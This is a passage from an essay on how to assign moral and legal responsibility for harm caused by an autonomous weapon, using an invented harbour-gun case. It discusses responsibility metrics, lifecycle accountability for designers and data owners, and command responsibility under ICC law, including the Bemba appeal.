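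Recent work applies these ideas to several software agents acting together. *MACIE* values a group by the outcome when its members follow their learned behaviour and all the other agents follow a baseline. The shares therefore depend on the baseline, and the same agent may look helpful if the baseline is reckless and harmful if it is cautious. Mu and Najib (2026), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, model the agents as players who act at the same time in a game where chance affects what happens. They define each agent's responsibility after the event by comparing what happened with what might have happened otherwise, and divide it with the Shapley value. They also show how to compute Nash equilibria for agents that weigh responsibility against expected reward. In a Nash equilibrium, no agent can do better by changing only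 its own strategy.

A designer could use this score to discourage agents from causing harm. But an agent that weighs responsibility against reward will accept more responsibility when the reward is high enough. The score also has to track harm closely, or an agent may lower its score without making anyone safer.

### What the machine leaves uncertain

The degree of responsibility looks back at a particular event. The engineers Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, object that a designer needs to know how much a person will influence outcomes on average, in a world where both people and machines make errors. Their measure is

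Resp(Z) = H(Z|Y) / H(Z)

where *Z* is what the whole system does, such as firing or holding fire, and *Y* is everything the machine contributes. *H(Z)* is the entropy of *Z*, a measure of how uncertain it is, which for outcomes with probabilities *p* equals −Σ *p* log₂ *p*. *H(Z|Y)* is the average uncertainty that remains once the machine's contribution is known. If the machine settles everything, nothing remains and the human scores 0. If knowing the machine's contribution is no help in predicting the outcome, the human scores 1.

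Suppose the gun recommends firing or holding fire, a sailor makes the final decision, and half of all cases end in firing. The uncertainty about the outcome is then exactly one bit, as with a fair coin. If the sailor departs from the recommendation in 5% of cases of either kind, the remaining uncertainty is

−0.05 log₂ 0.05 − 0.95 log₂ 0.95 ≈ 0.29 bits

so the sailor scores about 0.29.

Douer and Meyer apply the measure to a simulated weapon whose operator always makes the final decision. The weapon and the operator each have their own imperfect evidence about whether an object is a target, and the operator combines the two sensibly. The operator's score depends most on how well each can tell targets from other objects. It falls below 20% when the weapon is more than twice as good at this as the operator, and is close to zero when the weapon is more than three times as good. When the two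 are equally good, the operator scores roughly 40% to 60% if both are accurate and 60% to 80% if both are poor.

The score can also rise when the operator's priorities differ from those of the machine's designers. In one of their examples, the machine is three times as good as the operator, who scores less than 10% when their thresholds for firing are similar. If the thresholds differ by a factor of more than ten, the operator relies less on the machine and scores 40% to 50%. A sailor who cares much more than the engineers did about protecting fishermen might therefore have considerable influence over a gun, even if it identifies targets better than any sailor can.

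Douer and Meyer conclude that requiring a human in the loop may achieve very little and may expose operators to blame for outcomes they hardly affected. This is a useful warning about jobs that consist of approving a machine's recommendations. But the operators in their model are perfectly rational and know exactly how good the machine is. The model also leaves out time, which is partly why a system that waits for approval can get the same score as one that fires unless somebody stops it, even though the difference would be very large if the operator had nine seconds to respond.

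The measure also credits the human with everything the machine's recommendations don't predict. Even if the 5% of cases in which the sailor departed from the recommendation were all slips of the finger, the score would still be 0.29. A sailor who ignored the screen and tossed a coin would score 1, and one who did the opposite of every recommendation would score 0, because the recommendations would predict every shot. Entropy also doesn't reflect the stakes. A sailor who departed from the machine in only one case in a thousand would score about 0.01, even if every departure prevented a disaster. A low score is therefore a reason to look closely at an operator's job, but it doesn't show that the navy could safely do without the operator.

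### Outcomes for which nobody is responsible

Each of these formulas starts from an outcome and assigns numbers to the people or machines behind it. In *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, the philosophers Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees (2009) instead start with three conditions for holding a person responsible and ask whether anyone meets them. The person must have acted from an autonomous choice, the act must have been a causal factor in the outcome, and the person must have had a reasonable opportunity to do otherwise. Braham and van Hees call it a responsibility void when several people's actions together produce an outcome for which none of them is responsible.

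*Voids or Fragmentation* gives a simple example in which two friends agree to meet but forget to say where. Each picks one of two equally likely places, and they miss each other. Each is responsible for where they went, but neither is responsible for the failure to meet, because neither had an option with a better chance of success. Both are responsible for forgetting to name a place, but that concerns an earlier decision. Braham and van Hees acknowledge that describing the situation already involves choosing whose conduct to judge. If two patrol boats miss each other in this way and leave a fishing fleet without an escort, there is a responsibility void only if the inquiry leaves out whoever should have set a meeting point.

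Committees are a harder case because, as the philosopher Philip Pettit pointed out, a group can reach a decision that every member opposes. Suppose a weapons board will approve automatic mode if a majority answers yes to each of three questions.

| Member | Does the gun work in rain? | Will the zone stay closed? | Can the operator stop it in time? | Member's own view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | Yes | Yes | Reject |
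| B | Yes | No | Yes | Reject |
| C | Yes | Yes | No | Reject |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | Board approves |

Pettit argues that no member can be held responsible for such a result, since all of them were against it. Braham and van Hees disagree, because a member could have blocked the approval by voting against their own opinion on one question. If A had also answered no on the closed zone, the board would have rejected automatic mode. They accept that no member would be responsible if voting this way were morally wrong. It might well be wrong on a safety board, since the questions are worth asking only if members answer them honestly. But the board could easily avoid the problem by adding a final vote on whether to approve, and whoever wrote the rules without one may bear some responsibility for the result.

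Braham and van Hees also prove a more general result, that a decision procedure can rule out both voids and fragmentation only if it has a dictator, meaning one person who can force any possible outcome whatever the others do. Responsibility is *fragmented* when the people responsible for an outcome are responsible for different features of it. For example, the commander might be responsible for the gun firing outside the closed zone, and the engineers for it misclassifying fishing boats as attack boats.

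The theorem shows that any procedure without a dictator allows voids, fragmentation or both, but not how often they will occur. It also treats every feature of an outcome, however trivial, as potentially relevant, although Braham and van Hees doubt that this accounts for all the cases. They would rather accept fragmentation than voids. That seems right for the harbour, where nobody could have forced every possible outcome and the contributors had such different jobs. The drawback is that an inquiry may have to compare unlike acts, such as extending a firing area and mislabelling a set of photographs, and people who want to avoid blame will dispute the comparison.

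## Designers, data owners and testers

By the evening of the harbour shooting, most of the people who had shaped the gun's behaviour were working on other projects. Their decisions still determined what the gun did, and the navy could not easily have changed some of those decisions.

### Decisions that users inherit

The table adds a few details to the invented case.

| What people decide early | Decision in the harbour case | Why later users cannot easily undo it |
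|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The ministry ordered a gun that destroys boats, not a barrier that stops them | On the night, the commander has only the gun |
| Split of tasks | In automatic mode, the gun fires after nine seconds unless a sailor stops it | The operator cannot lengthen the delay |
| Training data | The navy recorded almost no fishing boats in rain | Nobody can go back and film last winter's storms |
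| Error threshold | The engineers accepted more false alarms to miss fewer attacks | The setting is inside the software, and the crew sees only the word "hostile" |
| Interface | The screen shows a warning but no camera picture | The operator cannot check evidence that the screen leaves out |
| Test conditions | The test team worked in clear weather | Filling the gap takes boats, a firing range and a storm |
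| Stated limits of use | The manufacturer put the closed-zone condition in a manual, not in the software | The commander can obey the limit but cannot make the gun enforce it |

A commander can nearly always leave a machine switched off, which cancels all seven decisions. But if the ministry bought the gun instead of patrol boats, leaving it off may leave the ships in the harbour undefended.

The first decision is whether to build a system at all. In *Bridging Understandings of the Military AI Lifecycle*, Dorsey, Assaad and colleagues note that organisations set a system's goals, its acceptable risks and the division of work between people and machine long before anyone writes code. They want governance to start with the question of whether to use the system, and only then turn to how to use it responsibly. Britain's Ministry of Defence (MOD) is more relaxed. Its policy *JSP 936* accepts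 that some concepts might be impossible to deliver safely and ethically, but treats it as much more likely that a concept will succeed if people follow the right process. That may be true of most military software, but the policy gives officials little encouragement to reject an idea at the start, when doing so is cheapest.

The error threshold contains a moral judgement that users may never see. Suppose the classifier gives each boat a probability *p* of being hostile, and that the engineers assign a cost *M* to missing an attack and a cost *W* to firing on a civilian boat. Firing then has a lower expected cost than holding fire when

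pM > (1 − p)W, or p > W / (W + M)

If the engineers treat a missed attack as nine times as bad as a wrongful shot, the threshold for firing is a 1/10 chance that the target is hostile, and the gun will fire on a boat it rates as 89% likely to be civilian. Few officers would knowingly give that order, which would be hard to reconcile with the rule that soldiers must treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt.

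The probability also depends on the training data. Suppose half the boats in the recordings were attack boats, and a certain appearance was ten times as common among them as among civilian boats. The gun will rate any boat with that appearance about 91% likely to be hostile (10/11). If a commander extends the firing area into waters where civilian boats outnumber attack boats by 200 to 1, the true probability is just under 5% (10/210), but the gun's rating stays at 91%. The gun will then fire on boats whose true probability of being hostile is below even the engineers' generous threshold. Correcting the rating requires both the engineers' knowledge of the mix of boats it assumes and the commander's knowledge of the mix actually in those waters.

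Testers control what others can reasonably believe about the machine. If the team runs 300 trials in clear weather without a wrongful shot, it can say with 95% confidence that the error rate in such trials is below about 1%. A harbour with 2,000 civilian approaches a year could still see up to 20 wrongful shots, and the trials provide no evidence about how the machine performs in rain. A tester who reports both facts has made a substantial contribution, and one with the power to block a release could do more.

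### The case for earlier accountability

Conn and Bode (2025), in *Establishing human responsibility and accountability at early stages of the lifecycle*, argue that debates about military AI usually start too late. People ask who will answer if an autonomous system strikes a civilian, and this draws attention to the machine at the moment when humans control it least. Conn and Bode would ask instead who permitted its deployment, and how responsibility passed from one person to the next during development and testing. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

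1. It is reasonable to hold commanders and operators responsible for a weapon if they understand it well enough to predict the results of using it.
2. Users of conventional weapons generally have that understanding, but users of AI weapons may not, because AI can fail in unfamiliar ways.
3. People have more direct control over an AI weapon during research, design, testing and purchase than during use.
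4. So states should be willing to hold people accountable for decisions at those earlier stages if the decisions contributed to harm.

The third premise is only partly right. Early on, people have more power to change the machine but know less about where it will be used. Jones (2015), in *The Ironies of Automation Law*, notes that it is hard to know how people will use a technology before it has become established. If control requires knowledge as well as power, it may well be greatest during testing and purchase, when engineers can still change the design and the buyer knows the intended harbour.

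Conn and Bode think military leaders must stay accountable for the use of force. But they list questions that bear on whether it is reasonable to blame an operator or commander: whether the user had enough training on the interface, could keep up with the speed and format of the information, and understood the system's limitations. If the answer is no, they suggest that responsibility may have to fall on people at earlier stages. This claim should stay tentative, because those people could have good excuses too.

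### Three proposals

To identify these people, Conn and Bode recommend IEEE SA's *A Framework for Human Decision-Making through the Lifecycle* (2024), which they helped to write for the standards body of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers. It divides a system's life into nine stages:

1. Work before development, such as deciding on the purpose and requirements
2. Research and development
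3. Procurement
4. Testing and evaluation
5. Education, training and fitting the system to its users
6. Political and strategic decisions
7. Operational command
8. Tactical use
9. Review, reuse or retirement

Five activities continue throughout: evaluating legal and ethical concerns, handing over responsibility and knowledge, preparing the human users, testing and maintaining the system, and assessing risk. At each stage, an organisation can ask who decides, what they need to know, and who must receive that knowledge next. In the harbour, the rain warning was lost between testing and operational command. The framework would make someone responsible for that handover. It does not settle how much blame each person deserves if the handover fails, and its numbered list can suggest that design ends once use begins. Dorsey and colleagues observe that engineers tend to describe the lifecycle as a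 sequence, while lawyers and social scientists often mean a continuing interaction between people, institutions and machines. A software update fits the second description better because it changes the design while the system is in use.

Steven Jackson, Tarleton Gillespie and Sandy Payette coined the term "policy knots" for the way policy, design and practice shape one another, and Jones turned it into advice for lawmakers. In one of her examples, red-light cameras, the policy was to make junctions safer and the design caught drivers who ran red lights. In practice, some drivers braked harder when they knew a camera was there, and Jones cites evidence that rear-end collisions increased. A city that attended to all three would watch how drivers responded and then change the camera or the law. *The Future of HCI-Policy Collaboration* (Yang, Wong and colleagues, 2024) gives a medical case in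 which a diagnostic AI, the routines of the clinicians who use it, and malpractice law all have to develop together.

For the harbour gun, the policy is the closed zone, the design includes the target description, and the practice includes fishermen running for shelter in bad weather. A fisherman or harbour pilot could have told the engineers that small boats often head inward at speed before a storm. Asking them takes little effort and reveals something important. But connecting policy, design and practice does not by itself make anyone accountable. When everybody contributes over a series of meetings, it may be unclear who made the decision, so someone still has to sign for the target description.

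Human Readiness Levels come closer to a test that a project can fail. They are modelled on NASA's Technology Readiness Levels, which rate a technology from 1, a basic principle, to 9, a system that has succeeded in real operations. *Understanding Human Readiness Levels*, by Salazar, See and colleagues, describes a nine-level scale for whether people can use a technology. The scale has 74 yes-or-no questions, and each level requires supporting evidence before a project moves on. At level 1, the team identifies the relevant human abilities and limitations. At level 5, users try prototypes in realistic simulations. At level 7, the team must test the interface with representative users in the operational environment, and at level 8 it must test people and machine together in mission operations.

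The two ratings should rise together. A harbour gun that identifies boats well on a test range might have a high technology rating but remain below human level 7, because no ordinary sailor has tried to stop a wrongful shot in nine seconds while watching three screens. The ministry would then know, before purchase, that the operator's stop button was not yet a real safeguard.

The scale addresses a real problem. A study at Sandia National Laboratories, which works on American nuclear weapons, found that product development there tended to neglect the human part of the system. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory describes US Army technology that was not ready for its users, partly because engineers had not properly analysed the users' tasks. The US government adopted the scale in August 2025, according to the Department of Defense's *DoD Adopts Standard for Human Readiness Levels*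 (2025). There is less evidence that it prevents accidents. Salazar and colleagues report that the scale's developers applied it to known past failures, looking for the first question that would have caught each problem, which is much easier with hindsight. A single score can also mislead when the setting changes, since a gun that is ready for crews defending a warship at sea may not be ready for a crowded harbour.

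### Responsibility by design

*Responsible by Design* (2025), by the Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (GC REAIM), applies the lifecycle approach to military AI in general. The Dutch foreign ministry launched the commission in 2023. The paper's central idea is that people must design for anything they say ought to happen. If an operator ought to be able to stop a wrongful shot, someone must specify how much time and information the operator needs, and someone else must test whether the finished system provides them.

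The commission recommends that states adopt national policies that guarantee human responsibility across the lifecycle, identify points for intervention, and give companies incentives to design responsibly. It seeks a legally binding agreement in only one of its five core recommendations, the one on human control over nuclear weapons.

It also lists common weaknesses of machine learning. Models may perform poorly on inputs unlike their training data, absorb biases from that data, or be open to tampering. Such lists make it harder for designers to claim ignorance. Nobody could have predicted the particular fishing boat, but an engineer who has read the list should expect a classifier trained on almost no pictures of rain to do badly in rain.

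A more troubling guiding principle from the commission is that engineers should build systems so that ultimate responsibility for all critical decisions "remains with human operators". Read literally, this could leave the operator responsible for a shot that the engineers, the navy and the commander had nearly settled in advance. Under another principle, institutions must give people the training and support to exercise informed judgement, which helps if the institutions actually provide them.

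### Data owners

"Data owner" can refer to people with quite different powers. One may hold the legal rights to a recording without having seen it, while another decides what the machine will learn from it.

| Task | What the person controls | What the person can know about later use |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting | Where, when and in what weather the cameras record | Often little, if others decide afterwards what to build |
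| Labelling | Which boats count as attack boats, within the instructions | Perhaps only the pictures and the instructions |
| Licensing | Who may use the recordings, and for what | The buyer's stated purpose, but little after the sale unless the contract requires reports |
| Updating | Which new recordings the system learns from, and when | A great deal, if reports of errors arrive from the field |

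A labeller paid by the picture may never learn that the pictures are for a gun, and can't notice that the collection has no pictures of fishing boats in rain. The person who wrote the labelling instructions can notice both. Some decisions about data are also nearly irreversible. A collector who saves video only when an alarm sounds permanently loses the footage of ordinary traffic. A licensor who withdraws permission can stop further copying, but the withdrawal does not remove what a model has already learned.

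People who update the data have the best chance to correct earlier mistakes, but only if somebody tells them. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2025) includes feedback between users and developers that continues after deployment among its themes for good practice. In the harbour, a crew that reported every false alarm during manual operation would have given the navy the pictures it lacked.

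European data protection law already ties duties to actual control. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the "controller" of personal data is whoever determines, alone or with others, the purposes and means of processing it. A party that in fact makes these decisions is a controller even if a contract says otherwise. A firm that labels pictures on a client's instructions is normally a "processor" with narrower duties, but if it keeps the pictures to train its own product, it becomes a controller for that use.

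The European Court of Justice divided such control by stage in its *Fashion ID* judgment of 2019. An online clothes shop had put Facebook's "Like" button on its website, and the button sent visitors' data to Facebook. The court held that the shop could be a joint controller for collecting and transmitting the data, because it had chosen to include the button, but not for what Facebook did with the data afterwards. This is close to the principle that responsibility should match control. The shop still had to answer for starting the process, so the ruling is less lenient than it may look.

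The EU's AI Act draws a similar line for systems it classes as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants. The provider is usually the company that develops the system or markets it under its own name. Once those rules apply, Article 10 will require the provider to use training, validation and test data that is relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the intended purpose. The provider will also have to examine how it collected and labelled the data, what it assumed, and what is missing. Under Article 26(4), an organisation that uses the system must ensure that input data is relevant and sufficiently representative, but only "to the extent" that it controls that data. An employer that chooses which records to feed into the screening software would have this duty.

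None of these rules would apply to the harbour gun. The AI Act excludes systems marketed or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and the GDPR does not cover national security activities either. A country could still write the same rules into its military procurement contracts. They would suit the harbour well, since Article 10 also requires data that reflects the specific geographical setting where the system is used.

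### How far early responsibility extends

A designer can fairly be held responsible only for uses that a competent person would have anticipated. Conn and Bode acknowledge that some AI developers, in universities or commercial firms, may not expect their programs to end up in weapons. What is foreseeable also changes over time. If the enemy starts fitting its attack boats with stolen fishing transponders, the original engineers may have had no reason to expect it, but the team preparing the next update will have reason to once the navy has reported the trick.

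General-purpose components often raise this problem. Suppose the gun's engineers began with a free image-recognition model that a university had trained on holiday photographs. The university controlled what the model learned but had no say over its use in a gun. It should describe the model honestly, including its known weaknesses. The engineers chose the model for this purpose, so they are responsible for finding out whether it can tell boats apart in a storm. The university takes on more responsibility if it adapts the model for the navy under contract, because it then knows the purpose and can ask what weather the gun will be used in.

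It is harder to say what designers owe when users ignore their warnings. The harbour commander violated a condition in standing orders by using automatic mode outside the closed zone. The engineers can say that they designed the gun for waters without civilian boats, which is a good defence if such violations were rare and surprising. But if the manufacturer knew that crews on other bases regularly extended the zone, it should have designed for that misuse.

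The engineers could have blocked the gun's automatic mode outside a stored boundary. Such a lock would enforce the limit much more strongly than a paragraph in a manual, but it could also leave a ship defenceless against an attack from an unexpected direction. A reasonable compromise is an override that displays the untested conditions and then requires the commander to enter a reason. The commander would keep the authority to extend the area, but would see the warning about rain first.

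The legal scholar Afonso Seixas Nunes has warned that programmers could become scapegoats. A version-control system, which stores each change to a program with its author and date, may identify the junior engineer who typed in the firing threshold, while the manager who demanded fewer missed attacks may have done so in a conversation that nobody wrote down. Investigators who follow the best records will find the engineer first. To assign blame fairly, they need to ask who had the authority to choose a different threshold, and whether the engineer understood what the number meant and could have objected.

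### A design made before the war

Suppose a programmer writes the target description in peacetime, four years before anyone attacks the harbour. A killing is a war crime only if it is connected with an armed conflict. The International Criminal Court's definitions require that the conduct take place in the context of such a conflict and that the perpetrator know of the facts that make it one. No conflict exists when the programmer does the work, so the programmer cannot know of those facts at that time.

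The date of the work hardly matters for careless programmers. The court generally requires intent and knowledge for war crimes, so a programmer who merely failed to think about rain would not be guilty even if the work took place during a war. The date matters mainly for a programmer who meant the gun to kill civilians. A prosecutor could argue that this programmer's conduct continues until the gun fires, or that the programmer committed the crime through a commander who knew nothing about the plan, but neither argument is certain to succeed.

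Complicity is another possible basis for liability, because help can come before the crime. But someone else must commit the crime, and perhaps nobody has if the gun misclassifies a boat that everyone else wanted to spare. The court's statute also requires this kind of helper to act for the purpose of facilitating the crime, so knowing that it might happen is not enough.

In 1946, a British military court in Hamburg tried three men from a firm that had supplied the poison gas Zyklon B to Auschwitz. It convicted the owner and his deputy and acquitted a technician, Joachim Drosihn. The court's legal adviser had told it that knowing how the gas was used could not make Drosihn guilty unless he had been in a position to influence or prevent the supply. The same test would protect many junior programmers, but not the executives who decide what to sell.

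That firm supplied the gas during the war, and software makers increasingly do part of their work during a conflict too, when engineers send out updates after the fighting has started. Ordinary criminal law may also cover carelessness, through offences such as negligent manslaughter that don't require a war. A prosecutor would still have to connect a death to something a particular person did years earlier.

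### Records that lead back to a decision

Assaad and Hepworth (2025) define responsible AI partly by whether people can trace actions, and account for them, across a system's lifecycle. For the harbour shot, an investigator would work backwards:

1. The gun's log identifies the software version, the sensor readings, the classifier's rating and the threshold.
2. The version history links that software to a particular training run, its settings and the people who approved them.
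3. The data record shows when, where and in what weather the navy made the recordings, who labelled them, and under what instructions.
4. The requirements file gives the reasons for the target description and the threshold, and the alternatives that the team rejected.
5. The test report lists the conditions that the team covered and those that it left out.
6. The handover record shows who received the rain warning and whether they acknowledged it.

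Dorsey and colleagues recommend keeping much of this from the planning stage onwards, including intended uses, assumptions, test methods, known limitations and lessons from operations. They also warn that lifecycle governance can turn into a checklist that looks responsible without preventing much harm. A box marked "data reviewed" is far less useful to an investigator than a note saying that the reviewer found eleven pictures of fishing boats in rain, asked for more and got none because of the delivery date. Such a note also protects the reviewer.

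If the navy has kept the software and the data, investigators can also test whether an early decision made a difference. They can replay that evening's sensor readings through the same classifier with a higher threshold, or train new versions with more pictures of rain and see whether those still rate the boat as hostile. Because training involves chance, they would need several versions, and they might find that eight out of ten no longer rate the boat as hostile. That would be good evidence that the missing pictures contributed to the deaths. Whether anyone was to blame for leaving them out would depend on what the navy's data team knew at the time and whether it could have collected more.

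## Commanders

The harbour gun could fire on its own only in automatic mode. The commander decided whether, where and when to use that mode, but did not choose the training data, the firing threshold or the nine-second delay. Commanders can also choose the class of target, give crews rules for using a weapon, and order them to stop. Miller, in *Command Responsibility*, adds measures that armies already use with human troops, such as no-fire areas around hospitals and a rule that only a more senior officer may approve an attack likely to harm many civilians.

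Miller, a US Army lawyer, imagines a weapon that hunts tanks and mistakes civilian vehicles for them slightly more often than a person would. A commander could confine it to a stretch of road far from any town, at hours when few civilians drive, and put up roadblocks. She could keep her helicopters for the towns, where pilots are better at telling the enemy from civilians. If the enemy might jam the radio link, she would decide beforehand whether the weapon should carry on without supervision or stop. The software's error rate would stay the same, but the weapon would encounter far fewer civilians.

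### Two routes to criminal liability

A prosecutor can charge commanders with their own war crimes, or hold them responsible for crimes their subordinates committed. The table follows the rules of the International Criminal Court (ICC).

| | Direct liability | Command responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Whose crime | The commander's own | A crime by forces under the commander |
| Conduct | Launching or ordering an unlawful attack, or contributing to one | Failing to prevent, repress or report the crime |
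| State of mind | Intent and knowledge | Knew, or should have known, about the subordinates' crimes |
| Harbour example | Orders fire on boats known to be fishing boats | Learns that a night crew is using the gun to kill fishermen, and does nothing |

Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the court's founding treaty, sets out the second route. For a military commander, the prosecutor must prove that:

1. forces under the commander's effective control committed a crime that the court can try;
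2. the commander knew, or in the circumstances "should have known", that they were committing it or about to;
3. the commander did not take "all necessary and reasonable measures" available to prevent, stop or punish the crime, or to have the proper authorities investigate it; and
4. the crime resulted from the commander's "failure to exercise control properly over such forces".

Saxon (2016) explains in *Autonomous Weapon Systems, Human Dignity and International Law* that effective control means the material ability to prevent or punish the crimes. Rank is only evidence of it, and several superiors can have it at once. The tribunals for the former Yugoslavia and Rwanda required that a superior knew or "had reason to know" of the crimes, for instance from alarming reports available to them. The ICC's "should have known" standard is stricter on military commanders because it covers negligent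 failure to find out. The ICC holds civilian superiors, such as a defence minister, liable only if they knew of the crimes or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated them.

### A weapon is not a subordinate

The second route makes a commander responsible only if a subordinate has committed a crime. The harbour gun is equipment, like a rifle, and not a member of the commander's forces. It cannot have the intent and knowledge that a war crime requires, and nobody can court-martial it. If it misclassifies a fishing boat while the gun's crew are trying to protect fishermen, no subordinate has committed a crime for the commander to answer for.

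Command responsibility still covers the people who use the machine. If a night crew deliberately turns the gun on fishermen, the commander must stop and report them. Saxon points out that designers can give a weapon, unlike a soldier, an off switch. He wants every such weapon to include an override for superiors, and argues that a commander who fails to use it to stop ongoing crimes should be criminally liable.

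Honest mistakes fit the doctrine less well. In the Lieber Institute's *Responsible AI Symposium*, the law professor Chris Jenks imagines a piloted aircraft and an AI-enabled one that each mistake a school for an enemy command post. Their commander learns of both errors and sends both aircraft out again, and they keep hitting the wrong buildings. Jenks thinks criminal liability begins once the commander knows or should know that further use would break the law, and is able to stop it.

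The moral judgement seems right, but the legal label is doubtful. A pilot who honestly mistakes a school for a command post has usually committed no war crime either, so there is still no subordinate's crime. The commander deserves blame for deciding to keep using an aircraft known to hit schools. A prosecutor would have to charge the commander directly for that decision, and at the ICC a direct charge requires more than proof that the commander "should have known".

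As a result, the ICC can convict a commander for carelessly failing to learn that sailors are murdering fishermen, but probably not for carelessly failing to learn that an autonomous gun will kill them. States could remove this difference by creating an offence of failing to supervise an autonomous weapon, modelled on Article 28.

Miller instead uses the doctrine to define meaningful human control. On his definition, people have enough control over a weapon if commanders can carry out the duties of responsible command. Commanders must be able to understand what the weapon can and cannot do and explain this to their forces, limit at least when and where it operates, and investigate effectively when it does something unexpected. Military lawyers already know these duties, none of which requires a person to approve every shot.

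This works well as a model for design, but Miller also expects it to provide accountability. He argues that an error is unforeseeable only the first time, so a commander who keeps using the weapon without investigating could be criminally liable. That depends on what counts as the same error. A gun might misread a boat in heavy rain in March and another against low sun in June, because of unrelated faults. The March accident would not have made the June one foreseeable in any detail, though it would have given the commander a strong reason to restrict the gun until somebody found the cause. Miller accepts that if investigators cannot explain a failure, commanders may have to restrict the weapon severely or stop using it.

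### The Bemba appeal

The phrase "necessary and reasonable measures" is vague, and ICC judges have disagreed sharply about what it requires of a commander with limited means. Jean-Pierre Bemba led the Mouvement de libération du Congo, an armed movement in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. In October 2002 he sent troops into the neighbouring Central African Republic to support its president, and over the following months some of them murdered, raped and pillaged. Trial judges convicted Bemba under Article 28 in 2016 and sentenced him to 18 years. In June 2018 the ICC (2018) reversed the conviction on appeal, by three judges to two.

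Bemba did take some action. He set up an inquiry, after which a court martial tried seven soldiers for pillaging minor items and small sums. He gave a speech to his troops, sent two further fact-finding missions, and wrote to the United Nations' representative in the country. The trial judges thought these measures grossly inadequate for someone with his power, and found that he mainly wanted to protect the movement's image.

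The majority on appeal reasoned first that commanders are not to blame for failing to do what they had no power to do. It added that commanders need not take every conceivable measure. They may weigh benefits against drawbacks and choose the measure that least disrupts their operations, if they can reasonably expect it to work. The majority also warned against hindsight, because it is easy to list afterwards what a commander might have done. Trial judges must identify specific measures that were available at the time and that a reasonably diligent commander would have taken.

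Bemba was a "remote commander" with troops in a foreign country. One witness had testified that his investigators depended on the local authorities for access, movement and contact with civilians. The majority held that the trial judges had paid too little attention to such limits, and had wrongly blamed him for the poor results of inquiries in which he took no part. To blame a commander for a defective inquiry, judges would have to establish that the defects were serious, that the commander knew of them, and that correcting them was both materially possible and within the commander's authority. This comes very close to requiring knowledge, ability and authority, the main elements of control.

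In the *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Sanji Mmasenono Monageng and Judge Piotr Hofmański*, the other two judges objected to how the majority treated the facts. The trial judges had heard 77 witnesses and admitted 733 items of evidence. The dissenters would have overturned their findings only if no reasonable trial court could have made them, whereas the majority was willing to overturn findings it seriously doubted.

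They also rejected the idea that Bemba had been unable to do more. According to the ICC's *Summary of the Appeal Judgment* (2018), they thought the majority had accepted his account uncritically on a fraction of the evidence, even though he could not point to any investigation he had attempted and found impossible. They asked whether he had done everything necessary and reasonable within his power, regardless of whether the defects in his inquiries were his fault. The trial judges had found that power extensive. He controlled the movement's money, could set up courts martial, and eventually ordered the troops home.

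Both sides therefore matched responsibility to power but disagreed about how much power Bemba had and how thoroughly judges must prove it. The dissenters seem to have the stronger argument about distance, because difficulty questioning witnesses abroad does not weaken a leader's power to discipline or withdraw his own soldiers. A contributor to the ICC Forum's *Invited Experts on Responsibility Question* likewise complains that the majority set the bar "quite low", given that the article says "all" and "necessary". The acquittal also had other grounds. The trial judges had ignored a letter in which Bemba said he had asked the Central African prime minister for an international inquiry. They had also counted against him his failure to move troops away from civilians, although the prosecution had never notified him of that allegation.

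The distinction between different powers also applies to machines. The harbour commander could not inspect the classifier or rerun the manufacturer's tests, but could keep the gun in manual mode or leave the firing area as it was. Being unable to take one precaution does not excuse a commander for failing to take another. A prosecutor who followed the majority's advice would name the exact measure the commander should have taken, such as keeping the gun inside the closed zone, instead of alleging poor supervision in general.

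In a separate opinion, Chile Eboe-Osuji, one of the judges in the majority, based Article 28 on endangerment (ICC, 2018). If a commander's duties arise from exposing people to danger, the same reasoning applies to arming a gun, even though the article's wording does not. Exposing people to danger is also close to what Himmelreich thinks commanders control.

### Intent when machines act fast

Article 28 seldom covers a machine's mistake, so much depends on direct liability, where the commander's state of mind is difficult to establish. Saxon argues that once weapons act too fast for people to supervise, it may be impossible to prove that anybody had a guilty mind. People who work through computers may also feel less responsible for what follows, an effect the engineer Mary Cummings calls a "moral buffer".

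Speed is probably a smaller obstacle to finding intent in commanders than in operators. The harbour gun took nine seconds to fire, but the commander had much longer to consider the order that put it in automatic mode, and a court would look for intent in that decision. A commander who sends a weapon out to kill civilians intends their deaths however quickly it works. Intent is hard to judge when the commander hoped that no civilian would die, but it would be just as hard to judge with a slow machine.

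Accountability gaps also arise without autonomous weapons. In September 2009 a German colonel, Georg Klein, ordered an air strike on a stolen fuel tanker in Kunduz, Afghanistan, which allegedly killed more than a hundred civilians. German prosecutors declined to charge him because he had not known that civilians were there. Saxon cites the case in arguing that autonomous weapons will create no "dramatic new" accountability gap, at least while designers build them to work in a team with people. He would rather have no one convicted for some deaths than convict people who had no guilty mind.

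### Whether accepting a risk is enough

A commander may know that an attack could kill civilians and go ahead without wanting them dead. International courts have applied different standards to such a commander. At the Yugoslav tribunal, awareness of a "substantial likelihood" that a crime would follow could be enough. In its 2003 judgment on Stanislav Galić, who commanded the Bosnian Serb forces besieging Sarajevo, the tribunal also held that a person who recklessly attacks civilians attacks them "wilfully". The ICC generally excludes recklessness and requires that the accused mean to bring about the crime or be aware that it will occur "in the ordinary course of events".

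Suppose the harbour commander believed there was a 20% chance that the gun would kill fishermen that evening. That is well short of knowing it would, but lawyers at the Yugoslav tribunal could have argued about whether 20% was substantial. Saxon thinks it would be relatively simple to convict a commander who uses a weapon in a crowded city knowing that it cannot reliably spare civilians. It may be harder under the ICC rule he describes, because the prosecutor would have to show that the commander knew civilians would be hit, not just that they might be.

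The case for including recklessness is that autonomous weapons make this state of mind typical. Their users seldom know which object a weapon will strike, so a rule that demands near-certainty would excuse most of the people who use them badly. Recklessness normally means taking an *unjustified* risk, so including it would not make a crime of knowingly accepting some risk to civilians, as almost every lawful attack near them does. Judges who know how an attack ended may find the risk more obvious than it was, but courts already judge whether a risk was justified in cases of dangerous driving. A stronger objection is that a conviction for attacking civilians puts a reckless officer in the same class as a murderer. A separate, lesser offence of reckless use would avoid that.

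Repeated use can turn a risk into near-certainty. If each night in automatic mode carries an independent 2% chance of a civilian death, the chance of at least one death over 200 nights is

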